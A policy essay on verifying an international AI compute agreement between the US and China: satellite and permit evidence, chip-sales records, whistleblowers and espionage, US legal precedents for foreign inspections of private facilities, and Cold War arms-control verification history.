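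Infrared images could show which sites are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because the chips inside never stop. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take infrared images at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and governments probably have better satellites. However, heat doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or serving customers.

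China can photograph American sites too. Shilov (2026) reported in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* that Iran used a satellite it bought from a Chinese company to target US bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

A government that wanted to cheat could put its chips underground, in an ordinary factory or under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites could spot an underwater site during construction but not easily afterward. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but that nobody can rule it out.

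Permits help in both finding and measuring data centers, and American ones are much easier to get. Data centers usually need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the permit often gives the number and size of the generators, the owner and the address. Many local governments post these permits online, and ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the federal and state registers that hold them. Utilities sometimes publish site data too. The Memphis utility labeled the substations at Colossus on a satellite image and gave their capacity. In China, local officials publish some notices, such as one in September that reported the completion of Horinger's fourth AI building. But permits describe plans, which builders often change.

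### Following the chips

Customs records and sales figures show how many chips a country has, but not where in the country they are. Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The Chinese share is twice the 5% that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese owners, no doubt partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Exporting and importing countries both publish trade statistics, so an outsider can sometimes catch a false entry by comparing them, as with the servers that arrived in China from Malaysia.

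Nvidia reports its China revenue to investors and made special chips for that market, so ChinaTalk could estimate legal imports much more closely than smuggled ones. Washington, unlike Beijing, can also demand Nvidia's detailed records. Huawei publishes no comparable investor reports.

Public evidence about American buyers is good but indirect. Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud customers supply a little over half of its data center revenue, without giving each one's share. Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's share at about 21%. For the chips Google designs itself, Epoch AI uses disclosures by Broadcom, Google's partner, which imply that Google spent $12–13 billion on them in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner.

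Chinese companies' filings cover much less. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and rents nearly all of it. It is privately held and files no annual report with American regulators. Two of its landlords, GDS and VNET, are listed in the United States, but they won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026.

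Foreign analysts have still learned a lot. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, although published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, identified 856 organizations involved in building AI data centers. At least 88 of them had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions.

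Analysts can also visit sites. In September 2026, Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues toured a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes its power supply, cooling and costs, but introduces its tenants only as "two internet giants".

ChinaTalk added up the compute that Chinese AI services and training runs would need and got at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. The total rises to 2.8 million if companies keep only 20% of their chips busy, and outsiders don't know the real share.

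### People who talk

Employees know some of what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's model GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors to the people who might know about a hidden site. According to a local report, nearly 30,000 construction workers were in the zone that Tan and colleagues visited.

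Leaks already happen in China. In 2026, remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors became public. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, he put the company's allocation at roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. However, leaking an investor transcript is fairly safe compared with leaking the address of a secret military cluster.

Baker and colleagues argue that a state could block a whistleblower's message as well as punish the sender. Secure messaging software is little help to someone whose employer controls their computer, or who works under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the two states agree to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building secured by the other side. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit wouldn't give anyone away. Inside, each employee would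 read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether they were true. Foreign officials would not see the document, and the employer would not see the answer. Whistleblowers could receive money, and asylum if they needed it.

This proposal needs the host state's agreement. It could also fail if only a small, loyal group carried out the violation, and Baker and colleagues expect such groups to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. A state might leave people who know about a secret site off the list of visitors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, though this check would work better for researchers than for soldiers.

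Without an agreement, an employee in either country who told the rival government about a secret cluster would take a serious legal risk. In the United States, giving trade secrets to a foreign government carries a sentence of up to 15 years. American law protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to American officials, but not to Chinese ones. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" even if they are unclassified. The maximum sentence for espionage in China is death.

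The larger difference is whom employees can tell at home. An American engineer can talk to a newspaper, a senator or a regulator, and anything that becomes public will reach Beijing. The engineer may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, but for an ordinary commercial data center that is usually a matter for a civil court. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, even pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips, and paid out about $600 million in 2023. A Chinese engineer has no independent newspaper or opposition politician to go to. Asylum helps only those who can leave, and their relatives may have to stay behind.

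### Spies

Each government can also steal information about the other's compute. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that Chinese hacking of the US government and defense contractors goes back more than twenty years, and that a 2009 operation took intellectual property from large technology companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

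Espionage is the only method here that could show how a rival's chips are being used without the rival's help, since a hacker inside a data center may be able to see what they are running. But a government that catches cheating this way may not want to reveal how it knows, and Baker and colleagues point out that other countries would find the evidence hard to verify. The target also can't tell whether the intruder came to count chips, steal a model or break something. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, attackers stole intellectual property from one American company's AI data center and, at another, targeted a component whose loss would have shut the facility down for months.

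### Is the open society easier to check?

For a single large site, the American public record is usually fuller than the Chinese one. It tends to give the owner, the power supply and the construction history, and sometimes the exact chips. At Horinger, in China, outsiders have only estimates of the chips.

The comparison is closer for whole countries because the American stock is so large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database in November 2025 that covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 2026 the database covered 46%. If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States, then at least 26% is in American buildings the database doesn't cover, even if every site it does cover is American. On the end-2025 world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is more than 5 million, about twice China's official total for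 September 2026. These figures are rough. The 46% could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, and at the top of that range the American gap could disappear. Still, an analyst in Beijing who knew roughly how many chips Microsoft owned could easily miss a few hundred thousand of them.

The United States can find some of China's compute without permission. China's largest sites are recent and concentrated in a few hubs, and the US government can get Nvidia's records of what it legally sold there. Smuggled chips and Huawei's own chips are harder to find because they have no reliable sales records.

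American companies are about as secretive about their customers as Chinese companies are. AI developers' deals to rent particular data centers are often secret, and cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute it rents. The November licensing rule may give Washington a better count, but Beijing could probably get one sooner by asking the Chinese companies that rent the compute.

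Colossus 2 is an exception, because SpaceX had to tell investors about its largest customer. Cleanview, citing the filing, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, after which someone else could use the chips.

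## Can US law open private facilities to foreign inspectors?

American companies have let foreign inspectors into their facilities for decades. Soviet officials began watching the gates of a privately owned missile plant in Utah in 1988, and international inspectors have visited American chemical plants since 2000. Washington could reuse much of the law behind those visits to let inspectors count the chips in a private data center. That law would help much less with checking what the chips are doing or searching an undeclared building.

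### Which chemical plants have to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest model because it covers products with innocent uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Member states, including the United States and China, declare the plants that handle such chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them.

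The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three schedules by weapons risk and adds a broad category of unscheduled organic chemicals. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets the quantities above which a US site is open to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Inspection threshold (per year) | Notice to the US government | Longest routine visit |
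|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and ricin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set in an agreement for the site |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies have to declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the quantity that triggers inspections, so officials know about many plants that no inspector will visit. About 725 businesses have to report, according to PolicyRisk (2025), which summarized a Commerce Department notice. They report to BIS, the bureau that licenses exports of AI chips, and BIS staff escort the foreign inspectors.

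### Consent or a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it made warrants easier to get for such inspectors than for the police. Inspectors who don't suspect a violation can still get a warrant by showing a judge that they picked the business under a neutral plan, such as one that spreads inspections across an industry.

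Congress followed that approach in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. When the OPCW announces a visit, the State Department must notify the plant in writing, within six hours if possible. BIS then asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner hasn't agreed within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant.

To get the warrant, the government has to swear in an affidavit that the plant is subject to reporting and routine inspection, and that the OPCW selected it by the treaty's procedures. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW has to choose plants at random, weighting the draw by geography and by what it knows about the sites. If the affidavit covers all the required points, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. Anyone who then blocks the inspectors risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and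 up to a year in prison.

A member state that suspects another of cheating can also ask the OPCW for a "challenge inspection" of any site in the other country, including private sites that don't have to declare anything. The OPCW gives the US government at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and the visit can last 84 hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause (specific evidence of a violation). Member states seem reluctant to request these inspections. None of the 193 did so in 2024, according to OPCW (2025).

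### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector at a chemical plant could learn a competitor's methods. The usual safeguard is managed access, rules that let the host hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Confidential Business Information*, the host team can cover or remove business secrets that the inspection doesn't need. Inspectors can't look at research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it. They can see shipment records, because a plant's deliveries help show whether it declared the right quantities.

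Congress also required an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team and barred employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining. A company therefore has less reason to worry that a treaty inspection will end in a pollution fine. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential during their employment and for five years afterward.

If secrets leak, the company can sue the US government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so a government that discloses them after promising confidentiality may have to pay compensation, as it would for taking land. The 1998 act extends this to leaks by foreign inspectors. The company has to present initial evidence that someone divulged or took its information, and the government then has to disprove the claim.

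A compute registry built under the Defense Production Act could leave Washington unable to share companies' confidential data with Beijing. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 instructs officials to give confidential information to the OPCW and other member states in accordance with the treaty. Congress could solve the registry problem by writing the same instruction into a compute law.

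The protections seem to have worked. By November 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hosted 100 industry inspections without any reported loss of confidential information, according to its *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). That is the host agency's own account, and a company may not notice that someone has copied its process. But companies that believed they had lost secrets had a strong reason to report it, because they could claim compensation.

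### The president's power to refuse

The act lets the president refuse any request to inspect an American facility if the visit "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". It also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty called these provisions "treaty-breaking" and lobbied Congress to amend them.

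The objection to the presidential veto is strong. A government with something to hide can always call an inspection a threat to its security, and other countries can claim any right that Washington claims. The ban on exporting samples is less damaging, since inspectors can analyze a sample on site or in an American laboratory, though other countries then have to trust that laboratory. A compute agreement with a similar veto would give Beijing almost no assurance about the sites that worried it most.

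### A three-year delay

The United States ratified the treaty on April 25, 1997, and had to declare its chemical industry by July. According to the Arms Control Association, the declaration it submitted in May left out commercial plants because Congress had not yet passed a law requiring them to report. Other members were also late. Before Congress acted, only 78 of the 108 members had filed declarations, and nearly half of those were late.

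President Clinton signed the act in October 1998. The Commerce Department published its draft rules in July 1999 and issued the regulations on December 30, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Companies had until the end of March 2000 to file. The first industry inspections followed in May, three years after the treaty took effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000).

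Other countries had to host some of the industry inspections that the OPCW had planned to carry out in the United States in 1999. European governments complained that their countries had received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998, according to the Acronym Institute. Even after the rules came out, the Commerce Department refused to host two teams at once or to accept visits within a week of each other, citing staffing, its budget and the protection of business secrets.

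Inspections afterward averaged about one a month. A Commerce Department official counted 35 since May 2000 (Goldman 2002), and the total had reached 67 by February 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Worldwide, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, including 137 at plants making unscheduled chemicals.

A similar delay would do more harm in a compute agreement. If China's official compute total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be more than 15 times larger after three years, and nearly all of it would have been added while lawyers were still drafting the rules.

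### Nuclear inspections and the security exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has access to private American sites, under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which took even longer to arrange. The United States signed it in June 1998, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the Commerce Department issued its rules in October 2008. The agreement entered into force in January 2009.

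The nuclear procedure resembles the chemical one. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, and the site has four hours to consent. If it doesn't, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seeks an administrative warrant. Under BIS's *Complementary Access* (2008), the host team can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment. If that keeps the inspectors from answering their question, the host team must make every reasonable effort to find them another way to answer it. If the inspectors can't enter a building, BIS may offer them access to a neighboring one.

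But the US government kept much tighter control. Inspectors receive no information of direct national security significance, and they can visit an undeclared location only if Washington agrees. They need the host team's permission to take away any document, photograph or sample.

Other countries can accept these limits because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States as one of five states with nuclear weapons, so nobody relies on the IAEA to show that the country has no bombs. Washington accepted inspections largely to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that their nuclear companies were not the only ones bearing the burden of inspection.

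A compute agreement would have a different purpose. If it limited the training of powerful models, Beijing would care most about the clusters used by the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. With an exclusion like the nuclear one, a cloud company could declare a building, rent half of it to the military and keep inspectors out of that half. Beijing could do the same with its military tenants, and the agreement would cover only commercial work in both countries.

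### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The most intrusive precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To check that production had stopped, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, near Salt Lake City, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Russian inspectors took over after the Soviet Union collapsed and stayed until 2001.

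The arrangement lasted partly because the inspectors had a narrow job. They monitored the plant's perimeter and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or one of its stages. They had no right to tour the production lines, where Hercules was working on other weapons. A missile stage is also hard to disguise, so inspectors at the gate could check for banned missiles without seeing inside the buildings.

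Hercules was an easier host than a cloud company would be because it depended heavily on Pentagon contracts and was used to having government security officers on its premises. Amazon and Microsoft also sell to the Pentagon, but they earn most of their revenue from customers who never agreed to have foreign officials on site.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The United States rejected a similar system for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants and to accept short visits, some to randomly chosen sites. In July 2001 the Bush administration told the negotiators that it could not support the draft, even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

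The administration objected that inspections would not catch cheats, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ and clean up quickly. It also argued, as the drug industry had throughout the negotiations, that visits would put American biodefense work and business secrets at risk. A company's main asset might be a single strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry off in a swab. The industry's trade association opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations based on evidence of a violation. Industry support might not have saved the protocol, because the administration had its own reasons for rejecting it, but the lobbying left the draft with few defenders in Washington.

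The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped negotiators design the inspections and supported ratification, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. It also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

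The administration's objection about small laboratories is weaker for compute, because a cluster of thousands of chips needs megawatts of power and can't fit in a small room. The business objection is stronger, because a stolen copy of a model's weights can be used immediately, while a stolen strain still needs a factory and regulatory approval.

The commercial incentive is also harder to arrange. If inspections led Washington to relax its export controls, Nvidia would gain the most, but the hyperscalers would have to host the inspectors. Some hyperscalers could also gain if the deal let them rent more chips to Chinese customers. Without such an incentive, the hyperscalers would have much the same reasons to oppose inspections as the drug companies had in 2001.

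### Counting chips in a private data center

Congress could most easily adapt the chemical rules to a declaration of ownership. It could copy their two-level threshold, for example by requiring companies to declare any cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents and opening those above 10,000 to inspection. Officials could use the declarations to see where clusters were growing, and inspectors could concentrate on the large sites.

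It should also be possible to get a warrant for a routine visit. A law that required companies to register large clusters, combined with a random draw from the register, would closely follow the approach in *Marshall v. Barlow's*. The draw would have to be genuine, because if Beijing could name the sites it wanted to see, a company could argue in court that the selection wasn't neutral.

At the pace of chemical inspections, one a month, inspectors would need more than 33 years to visit the 403 large American sites that Guidi and colleagues listed. Chemical plants in the two lowest-risk categories can receive a combined total of 20 visits a year. Under the same limit, a given data center would have about a 5% chance of a visit in any year. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images and power data for the sites they didn't visit.

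Managed access would suit a count fairly well, because staff could switch off screens and cover customers' labels while inspectors counted servers and compared a sample of serial numbers with delivery records. The notice period is long enough for a team to reach the site but too short for an operator to empty it, since ten thousand chips fill about 1,250 standard servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms.

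### Checking what the chips are doing

That notice period would be useless for checking how a company uses its chips, because an operator can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes. Inspectors would need a record that the operator couldn't alter, and the chemical rules have no close equivalent. Under those rules, though, laboratories normally look only for chemicals the plant should have declared, so they can find a nerve agent without working out the recipe for a legal product. The nearest thing in a data center would be the pass-or-fail programs of Confidential Computing, which Baker and colleagues don't yet trust.

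The 1998 act would also be an obstacle because it normally keeps inspectors away from research data, which includes nearly everything about an unreleased AI model. A compute treaty could override that rule, as the chemical treaty can, but companies would strongly oppose that.

Consent is more complicated in a shared data center than in a chemical plant. Under the chemical rules, the "owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge" of a facility can agree to an inspection, and a chemical plant usually has one company in charge. In a shared data center, a property company may own the building, a cloud company the servers, and many customers the data on them. The cloud company can let inspectors look at its machines, but it can't waive its customers' rights to their files. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when cloud providers can disclose the contents of customers' communications.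 Congress would have to write exceptions to the act to let inspectors see those contents, but it would probably exclude customer data from inspections instead.

Compensation could also become very expensive. If an inspector stole a chemical process, the government might owe the company its lost profits on one product, but a claim that an inspector helped steal the weights of a leading AI model could run to billions of dollars. To avoid paying, the government would have to prove that the leak came from somewhere else. It might never find out where the leak came from, because Chinese hackers already target companies' networks.

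### The problem with Chinese inspectors

OPCW inspectors come from many countries and work for an international organization. The president can reject any of them as a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. If China and the United States inspected each other, rejecting every Chinese inspector would end the inspections. The two governments could instead hire engineers from other countries, as the OPCW does, but each would then have to trust their reports. Few countries have many experts in large AI clusters, and a lot of those experts have worked for American or Chinese companies.

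A Chinese inspector skilled enough to recognize a disguised training cluster could also learn from its cabling and cooling how to build a better one. The secrecy rules would be hard to enforce once that inspector was back in China. The 1998 act requires the United States to impose sanctions, including a ban on arms sales, on a government that knowingly helps an inspector leak American business secrets. The arms ban would have little force against China because the United States stopped selling it arms in 1989.

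An arrangement like the one at Magna would avoid much of this. Inspectors could count the chips once, under managed access, and then stay outside to check the servers entering and leaving. They would never be near a running machine. But they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, so the arrangement would work for a limit on the number of chips but not on training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. It would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would reach many universities and small companies. The chemical warrants are a poor fit for ongoing access, since each one covers a single inspection with a start and end date, and most plants can receive no more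 than two routine visits a year. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

### Searching a building nobody declared

Checking that declarations are complete would face the greatest legal obstacle. If Beijing suspected that an American company was hiding 50,000 chips in a warehouse and the owner refused entry, the Justice Department would have to show a judge probable cause. Congress could help by making it a crime not to declare a large cluster. An undeclared building with 60 megawatts of cooling would then be evidence of an offense, though the owner could answer that it held ordinary web servers, which wouldn't have to be declared.

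Beijing might have better evidence from a hacker or an informant, but under the chemical rules, the notice to the owner would have to include the appropriate evidence or reasons Beijing gave for the inspection, which could reveal its source. Beijing might prefer to raise its suspicion privately and hope that Washington investigated, but then the government it suspected would be in charge of the search.

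Congress could make refusals rarer by requiring companies that want federal contracts to consent to inspections in advance. The 1998 act bars the government from making anyone give up a constitutional right related to the treaty in return for a contract or any other federal benefit. A compute law could leave that ban out, and the large cloud companies would then have to accept inspections or give up their government business. They would probably challenge the condition in court, and a negotiating partner couldn't count on inspections until the courts had ruled.

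## How did open and closed societies verify arms control in the Cold War?

For forty years the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how closely each could look at the other's weapons. The Soviet Union kept nearly all its military information secret, while Congress, the press and the Pentagon published much about American forces, so the same inspection could reveal far more new information about the Soviet side. Washington usually asked for inspectors and Moscow usually refused. Agreements before the mid-1980s therefore mainly covered what each side could detect from outside, with satellites, seismometers and other instruments. Then the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections, and American officials realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in some of their own buildings.

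### A ban first or controls first?

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control atomic energy. No country would have a veto on atomic matters. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each after the matching controls had taken effect, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His proposal, which the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), quoted in a telegram, would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed.

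Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Gromyko's would have ended that monopoly before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which already existed. By August 1946 Gromyko was arguing that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946).

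Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors in October that the Soviet position made the country seem opposed to the whole idea of verification, according to cables and letters described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a new point calling for inspection bodies within the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin probably conceded little with this offer. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

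The Baruch Plan had effectively failed by early 1947. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the Americans insisted on inspection until the Soviet Union offered some, then decided it wasn't so important. The same complaint returned in the 1980s. In the 1940s it was only partly fair, because American advisers had concluded before Baruch presented the plan that inspection alone could never make a ban safe. They wanted an international body to run the dangerous activities itself.

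### Photographs from the air

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a simpler exchange, called "Open Skies", in which the two countries would swap information about their military bases and let each other's planes photograph them. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), a diplomat's notes on Eisenhower's explanation of the idea, describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, said the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while leaving both countries' weapons in place or even letting them build more.

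Eisenhower told the Soviet defense minister, Marshal Zhukov, that Zhukov would surely have paid many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true only in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the photographs would reassure both countries that no surprise attack was coming. Both arguments were sound, because a photograph that shows bombers parked on a runway also shows an attacker where the runway is. And because foreigners could already buy good maps of the United States, the Soviet Union would have given up much more than it gained from mutual aerial photography.

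Moscow accepted some observation in principle. In late 1958 it proposed aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the border between East and West, according to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. These would have covered the area where an invasion of Europe would begin, without exposing the Soviet interior.

The United States photographed the Soviet interior without Soviet consent, flying U-2 spy planes over the country from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down on May 1, 1960. A summit in Paris collapsed over the incident two weeks later. Satellites took over that summer, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet long-range missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers, far fewer than it had feared.

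### Seven inspections or three

Instruments outside a country can help verify a nuclear test ban by detecting explosions in the air or underwater, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismometer. In 1958 Western and Soviet scientists jointly proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could identify 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of doubtful cases. The Soviet Union first demanded a veto over each visit. After Khrushchev suggested a fixed yearly quota in 1959, the two governments argued about its size. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the dispute through declassified American records.

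| Date | American position (inspections a year) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Drops the demand by leaving out underground tests | None |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If the Soviet Union hid ten tests among them and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would find at least one test about 90% of the time, seven would do so 53% of the time, and three 27%.

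However, the Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the number, but the American work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to correct it. If there were only 50 unidentified events a year, three inspections would have had a 50% chance of finding one of the ten hidden tests, almost the same chance as seven inspections on the old estimate. So some of the gap between seven and three may have come from a mistake that went uncorrected because the more open country had kept the work secret.

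The quota also mattered because inspectors could learn about more than tests. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly because they would get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, which is close to what Khrushchev accused the West of wanting. When Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, it said that the inspectors would be "NATO spies", according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By 1963 American satellites had already revealed much of that weakness, so keeping inspectors out protected less than it once had.

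Khrushchev seems to have thought his offer of two or three inspections was generous. An American official history, the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), describes it as a political concession by a government that considered inspections technically unnecessary. President Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five if the Soviet Union would agree on how inspections would work. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections at all, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty they signed three weeks later banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, where no inspectors would be needed. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, and negotiators didn't complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

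### Counting silos from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, avoided the inspection problem by limiting things that satellites could see. The 1972 agreements capped launchers (missile silos and submarine launch tubes) rather than the missiles or warheads inside them. Each government would check compliance with "national technical means", meaning its own spy satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The two countries had operated such satellites for more than a decade without discussing them publicly, according to The Space Review.

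Satellites could count silos, but they couldn't show whether a missile carried one warhead or ten. That left out the weapon that mattered most in the 1970s, missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. The United States had tested them and the Soviet Union had not. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that Washington offered to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, while leaving production legal. Under that offer, the United States could have stockpiled thousands of MIRVs while the Soviet Union couldn't test one. The delegation asked permission to add a ban on production, and Washington refused. Moscow might have rejected inspectors in any case, but it never got an offer that would have settled the question. Both countries went on to deploy thousands of the warheads.

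Soviet secrecy extended to the Soviet negotiators. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, told a 1994 conference that his side had never stated a figure for its own nuclear arms. The Americans supplied the numbers, and the Soviet diplomats agreed or adjusted them. "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources," he said of his colleagues in the Foreign Ministry, according to Savranskaya and Welch's transcript in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. Only the General Staff had the real figures, and it didn't routinely share them.

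Dobrynin exaggerated slightly. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 came with a signed statement of both countries' totals (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

| Agreed totals, June 18, 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

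American analysts learned little from these numbers, since they had already been counting the same silos by satellite. But the two governments could no longer argue about the starting point, and Moscow had officially declared figures that an outsider could check. Later treaties required much more disclosure. Under START I, signed in 1991, the parties exchanged the numbers, types and locations of their strategic weapons twice a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

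### Washington pulls back

Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending, and he needed Western governments to believe him. In the summer of 1986 he let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In September his government agreed at a conference in Stockholm that foreign inspectors could observe large military exercises at short notice, and that the country being inspected could not refuse. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had once offered before withdrawing the offer.

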